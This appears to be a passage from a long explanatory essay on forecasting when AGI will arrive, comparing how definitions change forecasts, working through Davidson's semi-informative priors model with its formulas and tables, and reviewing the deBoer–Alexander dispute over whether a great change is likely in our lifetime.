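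The harder question, about the "first general AI system", also requires work in the physical world. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a prediction market that copies the question's criteria, lists a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine, high scores in question-answering and programming, and the ability to assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions. Software that could do every office job would not meet this definition unless it could also control a robot well enough to assemble the model.

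The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a definition that leaves out physical work but is much stricter about other work. The system must be on sale and must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so expects this in 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting contests, say 2047. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the date by which the experts give it a 50% chance falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

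Definitions matter even within one survey. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a large 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years.

The shortest recent timeline is for a narrower ability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. They all expect this in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

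| Endpoint | Date expected | When forecasters answered |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| "Weakly general" AI, Metaculus | September 2027 | October 2026 |
| "First general" AI, Metaculus | November 2030 | October 2026 |
| AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | 2050, if before 2100 | April and May 2026 |

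The forecasts also differ in method and date, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 2027 and 2050 to definitions. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that over the previous 18 months superforecasters had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it. This is a reason to suspect 2050 is too late even for the institute's demanding definition.

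There are reasons to doubt 2027 as well. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier after METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, so outsiders can't check it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI at OpenAI and Google can complete only much shorter pieces of real work than such forecasts assume. Even Zvi, who thinks shorter timelines are right, puts the chance of an AI able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

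These forecasters all respond to news, but an estimate from Gott's rule doesn't take news into account until the event occurs. The Metaculus median for the harder question was February 2033 in June 2026, and by late October it had moved more than two years earlier. Over the same four months, the Copernican median moved about eight months later. The median for the easier question, Anthony's, has been less steady. It was October 2027 in October 2025, then moved to June 2028 and later back to September 2027.

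### Whether GPT-6 Astra ended the wait

Some people think that AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, greeted reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes his prediction that in a couple of years people will date the creation of AGI to "about this time". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived.

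Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials. The company's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step tasks and 59.3% on a test of realistic office work. These scores don't compare it directly with human workers, but they are not strong evidence that it outperforms them at most of their work. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI a very poorly defined term.

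ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which a player must work out the rules without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% on the standard test, which removes that memory. Anyone who had defined the endpoint as a score of 90% would therefore also have needed to specify how much the model could remember. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says that even the higher score isn't proof of AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

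The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Astra still falls short of conventional definitions of AGI, and that announcing AGI without first defining it muddies the debate, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports. The consultancy Forrester had published a definition thirteen months before its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), which says that Astra meets that definition and describes this as the first of four stages. Forrester and Marcus may agree about most of what Astra can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

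Forecasters still leave the endpoint undefined. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score "AGI 2027", the full text of the last prediction in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*. Benaich scores his own predictions every year and counts one with several conditions as right only if all of them come true, but this prediction has no conditions to check.

### Whether the 2020 median failed

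Turchin's post doesn't define strong AI either. No system met any of the definitions above by the end of 2020. That alone doesn't refute his estimate of a 50% chance of arrival by 2020, which left a 50% chance of later arrival. A better check is to compare his two estimates over a longer period.

| Chance, as of 2015, that AI would arrive by | Counting papers, doubling every five years | Counting years from 1950 |
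|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50% | 7% |
| 2026 | 78% | 14% |
| 2030 | 87.5% | 19% |
| 2050 | 99.2% | 35% |

If AGI arrived in 2026, as Forrester says, counting papers did better than counting years, because it gave that year a 3.2% chance, nearly three times the 1.1% from counting years. If AGI hasn't arrived, as Marcus says, counting years did better by a factor of about four, since it gave an 86% chance of waiting this long and counting papers gave only 22%.

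Harder definitions of AI would separate the paper-based and year-based estimates further. If the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI arrives in 2050, as its median expert expects, the paper count will have implied less than a 1% chance of so long a wait, and Turchin's remark that AI would almost certainly arrive before 2035 will have been badly wrong. If Metaculus's weakly general system appears in September 2027, it will have come about seven years after his shorter median and well inside his 95% range. Turchin could have used the outcome to choose between papers and years only if he had specified in 2015 what would count as the arrival of AI.

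## Davidson's model of AGI timelines and its sensitivity to start year and unit of effort

Turchin had two medians sixty years apart and no method for choosing between years and papers. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made the most systematic study of such choices. He estimates the chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036, given that it had not arrived by the end of 2020. He uses AGI in its usual sense, but adds that it must cost no more than a human doing the same work.

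Davidson asks what we should believe about AGI timelines if we had been in isolation since 1956, with one update a year on how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether they have built AGI yet. We would learn nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson offers the answer as a starting point, which we should then adjust for everything the updates leave out.

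### Laplace's rule

The model begins with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose we know only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely before any observations. He concluded that the chance of a sunrise tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

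For AGI, each trial is a year of research, and every trial so far has failed. If the unknown chance of success in a year is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, this is 1/(n + 1). The average chance of n + m failures is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance that the next m years will fail given that the first n did. The chance of success within the next m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

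Gott's rule gives m/(n + m) for the same wait, so the two formulas differ only by the 1 in the denominator. That difference vanishes as the trials get shorter, because counting in months or days instead of years makes n and m much larger relative to the 1.

By the end of 2020, researchers had tried and failed to build AGI for 64 years, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 16/81, or 20%, that they succeed in the 16 years to the end of 2036. Counting from 2000 gives 16/37, or 43%, and counting from 1800 gives 7%. At this stage, the estimate depends on the start year as much as Gott's did.

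Davidson rejects these figures because the rule would have given the hermit in 1956 a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. If each trial were a month, the ten-year chance would be 99%. Anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. A forecast that starts out so optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 failures, because only those failures have lowered it.

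Gott's rule has the same fault. One year after Dartmouth, it gives an even chance of AGI within another year, which is absurd.

### Four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's series of trials but lets the forecaster set four inputs that Laplace's rule fixes. The two familiar ones are the start year and the definition of a trial, which is the counting unit.

The third is the first-trial probability, the chance of success assigned to the first unit of effort. It reflects how hard AGI looked at the outset. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, whereas Davidson favours about 1/300 for a year of research.

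The fourth, the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the forecaster's estimate of the chance of success. The name comes from imagining that the forecaster had watched some trials before the research began. Laplace's rule is equivalent to having watched one success and one failure. A forecaster with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success has, in effect, watched one success and 299 failures.

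If the first-trial probability is 1/k and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(k + n/v). Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and we see fifty failures. With one virtual success, the chance falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/600, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 much too large, since fifty failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1 in 100. He finds the drop to 1/105 too small and settles on a range of 0.5 to 1 virtual successes. The choice within that range matters little when the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 varies only between 3.6% and 4.2%.

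With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial fails is (k + n − 1)/(k + n). When we multiply the corresponding fractions for the next m trials, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of success within those m trials is therefore m/(k + n + m − 1).

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a start in 1956, Davidson's model gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4%. Raising the first-trial probability to 1/100 gives 16/179, or 9%. Keeping 1/100 and moving the start to 2000 gives 16/135, or 12%. A first-trial probability of 1/2 gives Laplace's rule.

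### Imaginary years of failure

The new formula is Gott's rule with k − 1 added to the age, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 has the same effect as adding 299 years of failed research before the actual start. Gott's rule would give Davidson's 4% if people had been trying to build AGI since 1657.

Davidson points out that failures assumed in the prior are interchangeable with observed failures. If one forecaster puts the chance of success in the first trial at 1/10 and then sees ten failures, and another starts at 1/20 and sees none, both now put the chance of success in the next trial at 1/20. They will also respond in the same way to later results.

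The start year therefore matters less when the first-trial probability is low. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 removes 44 years of failure, which is most of a 64-year record but only about an eighth of a 363-year one.

| Start year | First-trial probability of 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 1650 | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
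| 1945 | 17% | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 20% | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 43% | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |

Each start year has some rationale. By about 2000, a billion dollars could buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. Engineers built the first digital computer in 1945, and around 1650 philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. Someone who thinks people have always tried to automate their work might start from 5000 BC.

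With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 adds less than a percentage point to the chance of AGI. With a 1956 start, raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/50 multiplies that chance by about eight. Davidson has made the start year much less important, but only by adding an input that matters more and is harder to settle. The date of the Dartmouth workshop can be looked up, but there is no record of how hard AGI should have looked in 1956.

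One clear advantage of the exchange is that an easier goal, such as a program that plays chess like a grandmaster, can have a higher first-trial probability in Davidson's model, whereas Gott's rule takes no account of the endpoint. Davidson admits, however, that his own judgements are probably too rough to respond to small changes in the definition of AGI. Current forecasters' disagreements about what counts as AGI are often that small.

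### Discounting the distant past

The row for 5000 BC gives about 0.2% whatever the first-trial probability, because seven thousand years of failure outweigh it. Davidson considers this misleading because technology advanced very slowly in the ancient world, so a year then was much less likely to produce AGI than a year now.

To give early years less weight, Davidson tries weighting each year by world population, by the growth of the world economy, or by the growth of output per person in France. He chose France because it has long records and stayed close to the technological frontier. In each case, the average year between 1956 and 2020 counts as one trial. The seven thousand years before 1956 then amount to 168 trials by population, 220 by economic growth and 139 by French output. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 3% under all three, compared with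 4% for a start in 1956.

Counting births reduced the importance of early human history in much the same way.

The weighting also limits what sceptics can infer from past failure. Even if we start in 5000 BC and give AGI a 50% chance on the first trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 is between 5% and 7% under the three weightings. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far cannot by itself justify a figure much below 5%. Someone who estimates 1% must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take many centuries. That seems right within the model, but people who give low figures often have other reasons that the model deliberately leaves out, such as a view about what current systems lack.

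### Comparison classes for AGI

To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson looks at how people have fared with projects that resemble AGI in some respect. He calls these sets of projects reference classes, though they are not sets of observers. He uses four and considers every argument from them fairly weak.

| Comparison class | Evidence or assumption | First-trial probability for a year |
|---|---|---|
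| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 11 examples, with a median of 75 years to completion | Above 1/3000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | 10 candidates, with less than half a success expected in ten years | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 |
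| Notable mathematical conjectures | An unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson gives the most weight to the first reference class, because AI is a serious field and AGI has been one of its central aims since 1956. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 25% chance of success within the first hundred years, and 1/50 means a 50% chance within the first fifty. But the 11 examples are all successes, so their median shows how long success took, not how many fields failed. Davidson tries to correct for this in his cautious figure, but he has no count of the failures.

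The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least relevant because solving a mathematics problem is not much like building AGI. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Only the last of these has been achieved. A forecaster who started from that list would choose a much lower first-trial probability than one who started from the 11 successes.

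Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best estimate, and says that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. He chose the four reference classes because he could get a number out of each, not because they were the most relevant.

In a 2023 survey, Zachary Freitas-Groff used comparison classes to estimate the chance that AGI will cause human extinction by 2070. The results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class, so the highest was more than 1,600 times the lowest. Davidson's optimistic estimate of the first-trial probability is only sixty times his lowest bound, but he was asking an easier question, because research fields often build what they set out to build. No technology has yet caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff had to use cases that were less alike.

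A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing Davidson's work, raised a different objection to the classes: if they justify a certain probability for AGI, they should justify a similar one for other technologies in them, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or highly accurate forecasts ten years ahead.

Davidson's second class is meant to catch this. Suppose ten fields had each been pursuing a transformative technology since 1956. If each had a first-trial probability of 1/300, we would expect about 0.4 successes between 2020 and 2036, which is believable. At 1/50, we would expect 1.2, which is harder to believe. For less promising goals, such as alchemy, Davidson would use a lower first-trial probability, an earlier start and a greater chance that the goal is impossible. These adjustments are reasonable,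 and they address the complaint that Turchin's readers illustrated with the EmDrive. But each requires another judgement about the particular technology, which the bare Copernican estimate was supposed to avoid.

### Researchers instead of years

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI, so Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of these trials.

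To set the first-trial probability in the new unit, Davidson assumes that his calendar-year figures are right for a typical research field, which he takes to grow by 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. Papers on AI had increased by about 11% a year over two decades, so a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

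Changing the unit from calendar years to typical years increases both the past failures and the future opportunities. The 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 typical years, and the next 16 as about 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, twice the calendar-year figure. Under Gott's rule, the change of unit would make no difference, because 40/(159 + 40) is the same fraction as 16/80. It matters here only because the 299 imaginary failures stay fixed while the other counts grow.

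Turchin also counted research, but he gave every paper the same chance of completing AI, whereas Davidson gives the same chance to every percentage increase in research. Davidson rejects the equivalent of Turchin's unit, a single researcher-year. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, that unit concentrates the probability of AGI in a short period a few decades later. If AGI doesn't arrive then, the yearly chance stops falling, and a forecaster would be as confident of AGI in the next year after a million years of failure as after a thousand. Turchin's count of publications also gives a constant yearly chance, of 13%.

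The case for percentages comes from a standard economic model, in which a 1% increase in total research always improves technology by the same percentage. Davidson adds the assumption that each 1% improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He accepts that this assumption is not trivial, and defends it mainly as a way to express uncertainty about whether AGI needs ten times more research or ten thousand times more. Someone who expects the last few improvements before AGI to be unusually productive or unusually hard would need a different unit.

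### Computing power

Davidson's third unit of effort is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. He counts from the computation one dollar would buy in 1956 to the amount used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which cost about $4.6 million to train.

To extend his model to 2036, Davidson has to forecast spending. His low forecast is that the most expensive training run by then will cost $100 million, and his high forecast is $100 billion. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so OpenAI reached the low forecast at least thirteen years early.

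Davidson also has to decide how much progress extra computation brings, and one of his methods compares it with research. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Total research roughly doubled in that time. He therefore treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation, which gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2036.

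His other methods use biology. One assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first thirty years, which he puts at 10²⁴ operations. Another assumes an even chance by the time a run matches all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The second target is 10¹⁷ times as large, yet it gives a 17% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 12% for the first.

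A forecaster who thinks AGI is far harder can end up expecting it sooner because the two targets have different start points. With the thirty-year target, Davidson counts failures from 1956, and by 2020 researchers had already put in much of the effort expected to give an even chance of AGI. With the evolutionary target, he starts counting only when training runs pass 10²¹ operations, enough to run a brain for two weeks. Researchers had passed that point only recently, so there were few failures to count.

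A final method assigns equal probability to each tenfold increase between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, leaves 20% for larger amounts, and gives an estimate of 22%. The four methods average about 15%.

### From 1% to 28%

| Unit of effort | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
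| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

In the rows for researchers and computing power, the higher columns also assume faster growth. The late start is 2000 in the first two rows, and in the third it is when training runs became large enough to match a brain. The central and high figures for computing power already give half their weight to that late start. With a 1956 start, the central figure would be 12%, so the later start accounts for 3 of the 11 percentage points that counting computation seems to add to the calendar-year figure.

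The start year also regains some of its importance in the lower rows. Growth in research and computation increases the number of real failures relative to imaginary ones, so ignoring the real failures before 2000 has a larger effect. In the row for researcher-years, ignoring them raises the high estimate from 15% to 25%.

Davidson combines the units by giving each a weight and then adjusting the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. Suppose three forecasters start in 1956 with first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, and we trust them equally. They would have put the chance of 64 failures at 12%, 61% and 94%. By 2020 we should therefore trust the first much less, and the weights become 7%, 36% and 56%. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

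For his central estimate, Davidson starts with 30% weight on each of the three units and 10% on AGI being impossible. After the adjustment, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 8%. His low estimate of 1% uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, gives no weight to computing power and starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. His high estimate of 18% uses a first-trial probability of 1/100 and mostly late starts. By 2100, the chance of AGI is 20% in the central estimate, 5% in the low and 35% in the high, so even the high estimate puts the median after 2100.

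Gott's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 from a 1956 start, just above the top of this range. Davidson says his work left him suspicious of the rule's reasoning. Nobody should expect a month-old building to last only another month, because we already knew that buildings usually last much longer. He thinks the rule is roughly right only for something that has already lasted much longer than we expected.

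He adds that with half a virtual success instead of one, we should expect a thing of age Y to last about another 2Y. That figure is the age divided by the chance of an end per unit of age, and the median is higher, at 3Y. Either way, the familiar forecast that a thing will last as long again as it already has depends on the number of virtual successes, which few people realize they have chosen.

### The reviews and the first trial

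Open Philanthropy published the report with three academic reviews and Davidson's replies. In his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, he discusses the objection that research is not a series of independent trials, each with the same chance of success. AGI could hardly have appeared in 1957, because later work had to build on earlier work.

Davidson tests how much this matters by supposing that AGI requires several separate achievements. He keeps the chance of success within the first hundred years at 25% and changes only the number of achievements. With one achievement, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. With two it is 5.4%, and with a hundred it is 6.9%. The chance rises because requiring more achievements moves probability from the early decades to the later ones.

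The result depends on not knowing how many achievements remain. If we knew that three independent achievements were still missing, and that people had been failing at each since 1956, Laplace's rule would give each a 20% chance of happening by 2036, and all three only a 0.8% chance. Naming three missing achievements is therefore a much better argument for scepticism than pointing to the years of failure. But this argument requires the achievements to be independent, and a breakthrough in one area of AI has often helped in others.

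A second reviewer found the central estimate as reasonable as any other single number but would not have bet on it. This reviewer wanted to keep the estimates separate because an average hides how much they differ. An 8% estimate that everyone accepts may call for different decisions than an 8% that is the average of 1% and 15%, especially if being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early.

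The economist Robin Hanson begins his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting papers that make their assumptions clear up front with those that scatter them throughout. The late start hidden in the figures for computing power is a scattered assumption, since it appears in a footnote to the main table.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) later explained the model in diagrams. One commenter on the LessWrong copy accepted a series of trials as a reasonable simplification but objected to the first-trial probability, doubting that there was any clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability informative about all the later ones. The commenter called the resulting prior useless.

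Part of this objection concerns the name. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/k means an even chance of success within the first k − 1 trials. Instead of asking about the first trial, we can therefore ask by what year someone in 1956 should have given AGI an even chance of arriving. Davidson's 1/300 corresponds to 2255. Davidson also says that we can do without trials and treat the model as a distribution over how much effort AGI will take.

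The rest of the objection is harder to answer, because rewording the question doesn't help if nobody can say whether the date should have been 2055 or 2955. Those dates correspond to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000, the ends of Davidson's preferred range, which give estimates of 9% and 1.5% respectively.

### The calendar-year figures at the end of 2026

If 2026 ends without AGI as Davidson defines it, there will have been 70 failed years since 1956, and ten years will remain until the end of 2036.

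| First-trial probability and start | By 2036, as of 2020 | By 2036, as of 2026 | Within 16 years, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000, 1956 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 1/300, 1956 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1/100, 1956 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| 1/100, 2000 | 11.9% | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| 1/2 (Laplace), 1956 | 19.8% | 12.3% | 18.4% |

Every figure for 2036 has fallen by three-eighths. In the formula m/(k − 1 + n + m), n + m is the number of years from the start to 2036, which doesn't change as time passes, so only the numerator changes, from 16 to 10. The last column shows that most of the fall comes from having less time left. For a window of the same length, six more failures make almost no difference at 1/300.

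With these inputs, the median arrival date has moved from 2383 to 2395. As with Gott's rule, it gets two years later for every year that passes.

Nothing that AI systems learned to do between 2020 and 2026 affects the table, because the hermit's bulletin reports only whether AGI has arrived. A year of rapid progress and a year of stagnation both count as one failure. Faster growth in the number of researchers or in computing power could raise the estimates in those two units, but it would not change the calendar-year rows.

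In 2021, Davidson suggested that readers who thought AGI was out of reach for the next five years should calculate as if it had failed to arrive by 2025. Doing so lowers his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. AGI, at least as he defined it, did not arrive by 2025, so 4.6% is the closest available figure to an updated estimate from his original inputs.

Davidson also warned that the model's forecasts for the next few years were too high, because it ignored how far the systems of 2020 were from AGI. By 2026, the same omission probably makes its forecasts too low. Metaculus forecasters, who can account for progress since 2020, expect AGI around 2030 even under the harder of the site's two definitions. According to Longterm Wiki, a review of timeline models found a similar gap, with medians after 2100 for models like Davidson's and around 2052 for models that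 estimate what AGI requires.

The hermit could keep the 2.6% figure without any error in reasoning, because the bulletin left out each year's progress. The rest of us know about that progress, so we would be mistaken to use the figure without the adjustment Davidson asked for. The adjustment needed has grown with every year of progress.

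## The dispute over whether a great change is likely in our own lifetime

Davidson set aside everything AI systems can do and still gave AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. The essayist Freddie deBoer uses even less information and is far more sceptical. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), he puts our species' age at about 250,000 years and assumes it will last another 50,000. A long human life covers about 100 of those 300,000 years. He asks how likely it is that the most important period in human history overlaps with that life, and answers 0.33%, but the correct figure is 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000.

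He concludes that we should be extremely sceptical when people say AI is about to transform civilisation, especially because people tend to overrate the importance of their own times. He accepts that a period can be special, but wants extraordinary evidence that a particular one is.

DeBoer chooses the total lifespan himself instead of using Gott's rule to infer it from the age, so his result depends on both ends of the span. If humanity lasts a million years in total, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000. One of his readers asked why he didn't start with farming or the first primates. Starting with farming 12,000 years ago and keeping his 50,000 future years gives 1 in 620. The most important change would be to count something other than years, which he mentions but doesn't pursue.

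### Years, people and growth

The people DeBoer criticizes include the blogger Scott Alexander, who replied within days in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024). Alexander first applies the principle to the past. He thinks humanity came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be false. That was only 41 years before he wrote, out of the 300,000 years humans have existed. Some would choose the Cuban missile crisis instead, but that only moves the date back to 1962. Neither date should seem a strange coincidence, since people in 184,500 BC could not have built nuclear weapons.

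Alexander, drawing loosely on an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, answers that the chance of an event falling within a given lifetime depends on what such events are spread evenly over. Asteroid strikes are spread over calendar time, so deBoer is right that the largest one in human history has only about a 0.03% chance of falling within a given lifetime. Great playwrights are spread over people. DeBoer says that about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so there is roughly a 7% chance that the greatest playwright so far is among them. For inventions, Alexander thinks the right measure is economic and technical growth.

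Growth is harder to measure than years or people. World output was about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and is about $120 trillion now, so two-thirds of all absolute growth has happened in his lifetime. Alexander doesn't trust this figure, because by this measure a small improvement to a modern tractor would be more important than the invention of farming. He prefers to give every doubling of output the same weight, which lowers the share to about 20%.

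DeBoer had objected that growth slowed about fifty years ago. Alexander therefore repeats the calculation with total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, because people who believe in the slowdown usually cite it. Judging by eye from a paper on the subject, he estimates that 35% of the absolute increase, and 15% of the increase measured in doublings, happened in deBoer's lifetime. He settles on 15% as the chance that the most exciting advance so far happened in that lifetime. So the slowdown lowers the estimate by about a quarter, leaving it far above 0.03%.

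To extend this estimate to AI, Alexander uses economist Robin Hanson's definition of a singularity as an economic change as large as the arrival of farming or industry. There have been two such changes, so he doubles the 15% to get 30%. As a check, he notes that the Industrial Revolution was only three or four lifetimes ago.

| What the event is spread evenly over | Chance that it falls in one lifetime | Strength of evidence needed to reach 50% |
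|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 0.033% | 3,000 to 1 |
| People | 7% | 13 to 1 |
| Growth | 15% | 6 to 1 |
| Growth, for a change as large as farming or industry | 30% | 2.3 to 1 |

The last column shows how many times more likely our evidence would have to be if the great change were coming in our lifetime than if it were not. Statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. Evidence that strong for imminent AI would fall far short of what someone who counts years needs, but would easily be enough for someone who counts growth. deBoer and Alexander both assume that our position is nothing special, but deBoer concludes that we can't expect AI soon, while Alexander concludes that we can.

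Gott's rule gives the same contrast if we treat AGI as an event with no precedent. If we measure the past in years, starting with the origin of the species 250,000 years ago, the chance of AGI in the next century is 100/250,100, or 0.04%. If we measure it in growth, and suppose that the rest of our lives brings further growth equal to Alexander's 15%, the chance is 15/115, or 13%.

Growth is the more sensible unit for AI, because AI needs computers, electricity and many engineers. Alexander's numbers are much less secure than the choice of unit, and he presents them as guesses. One difficulty is that the result depends on the start point. Output tripled in deBoer's lifetime, and for that to be a fifth of all growth, output must have grown about 240-fold in total, from a starting economy of about $500 billion a year. If we start instead with a million Stone Age people who each produced $500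 worth of goods a year, output has grown 240,000-fold and his lifetime's share is 9%.

Alexander also counts only growth up to now, whereas deBoer's 300,000 years include a future. If the economy grew by 2% a year for another thousand years, deBoer's lifetime so far would contain only about 4% of all past and future growth. This matters for estimating when the greatest change in all of history happens, but it matters less for estimating whether another large change is coming soon, which depends only on the rate of such changes and the amount of growth ahead. If two such changes occurred over all past growth, and the economy then grows by another 15% of that total, the chance of at least one more is 26%. That is close to Alexander's 30%, but the rate is estimated from only two cases.

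Alexander thinks people should readily abandon these figures when they have more specific evidence. For example, the chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number.

### Being surprised by the end of the world

Alexander also applies the 7% figure to the apocalypse. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all the people who ever lived would have been alive to see it. He says being among them would be about as surprising as having been born in North America.

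He admits that this is not the chance that the world will end in our lifetime. The end could be millions of years away, after trillions more people have lived, and he doesn't know how to allow for that. He offers 7% with a question mark, adding that his own attempts at the Doomsday argument sometimes give a higher figure.

The 7% is how likely we were to be alive at the end, given that the end is now. Two people could agree on it even if one of them had just learned that a large asteroid was about to hit. A forecast also needs a prior, and Gott's rule uses the vague one. About 117 billion people have been born so far, and at the present rate about 10.6 billion more will be born in the next eighty years, so the rule gives an 8% chance of an end in that time. The two figures are close because about as many people are born in a lifetime as are alive at once. A different prior could change the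 8% to 50% or one in a million without changing the 7%.

### MacAskill's million centuries

Five years before deBoer, the philosopher William MacAskill made a more careful argument of the same kind in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He asks when someone who cares about the distant future could do the most good by spending a given amount of money directly instead of investing it. If the answer is some later century, altruists today should consider saving. A century full of great events may not be influential in his sense, if nobody living in it knows how to affect them.

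MacAskill supposes that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which is about when the last stars will form. This gives an expected future of at least a million centuries. If each is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a 1 in a million chance. He thinks the last centuries matter less, so he counts only the first tenth of that future, which raises the chance to 1 in 100,000.

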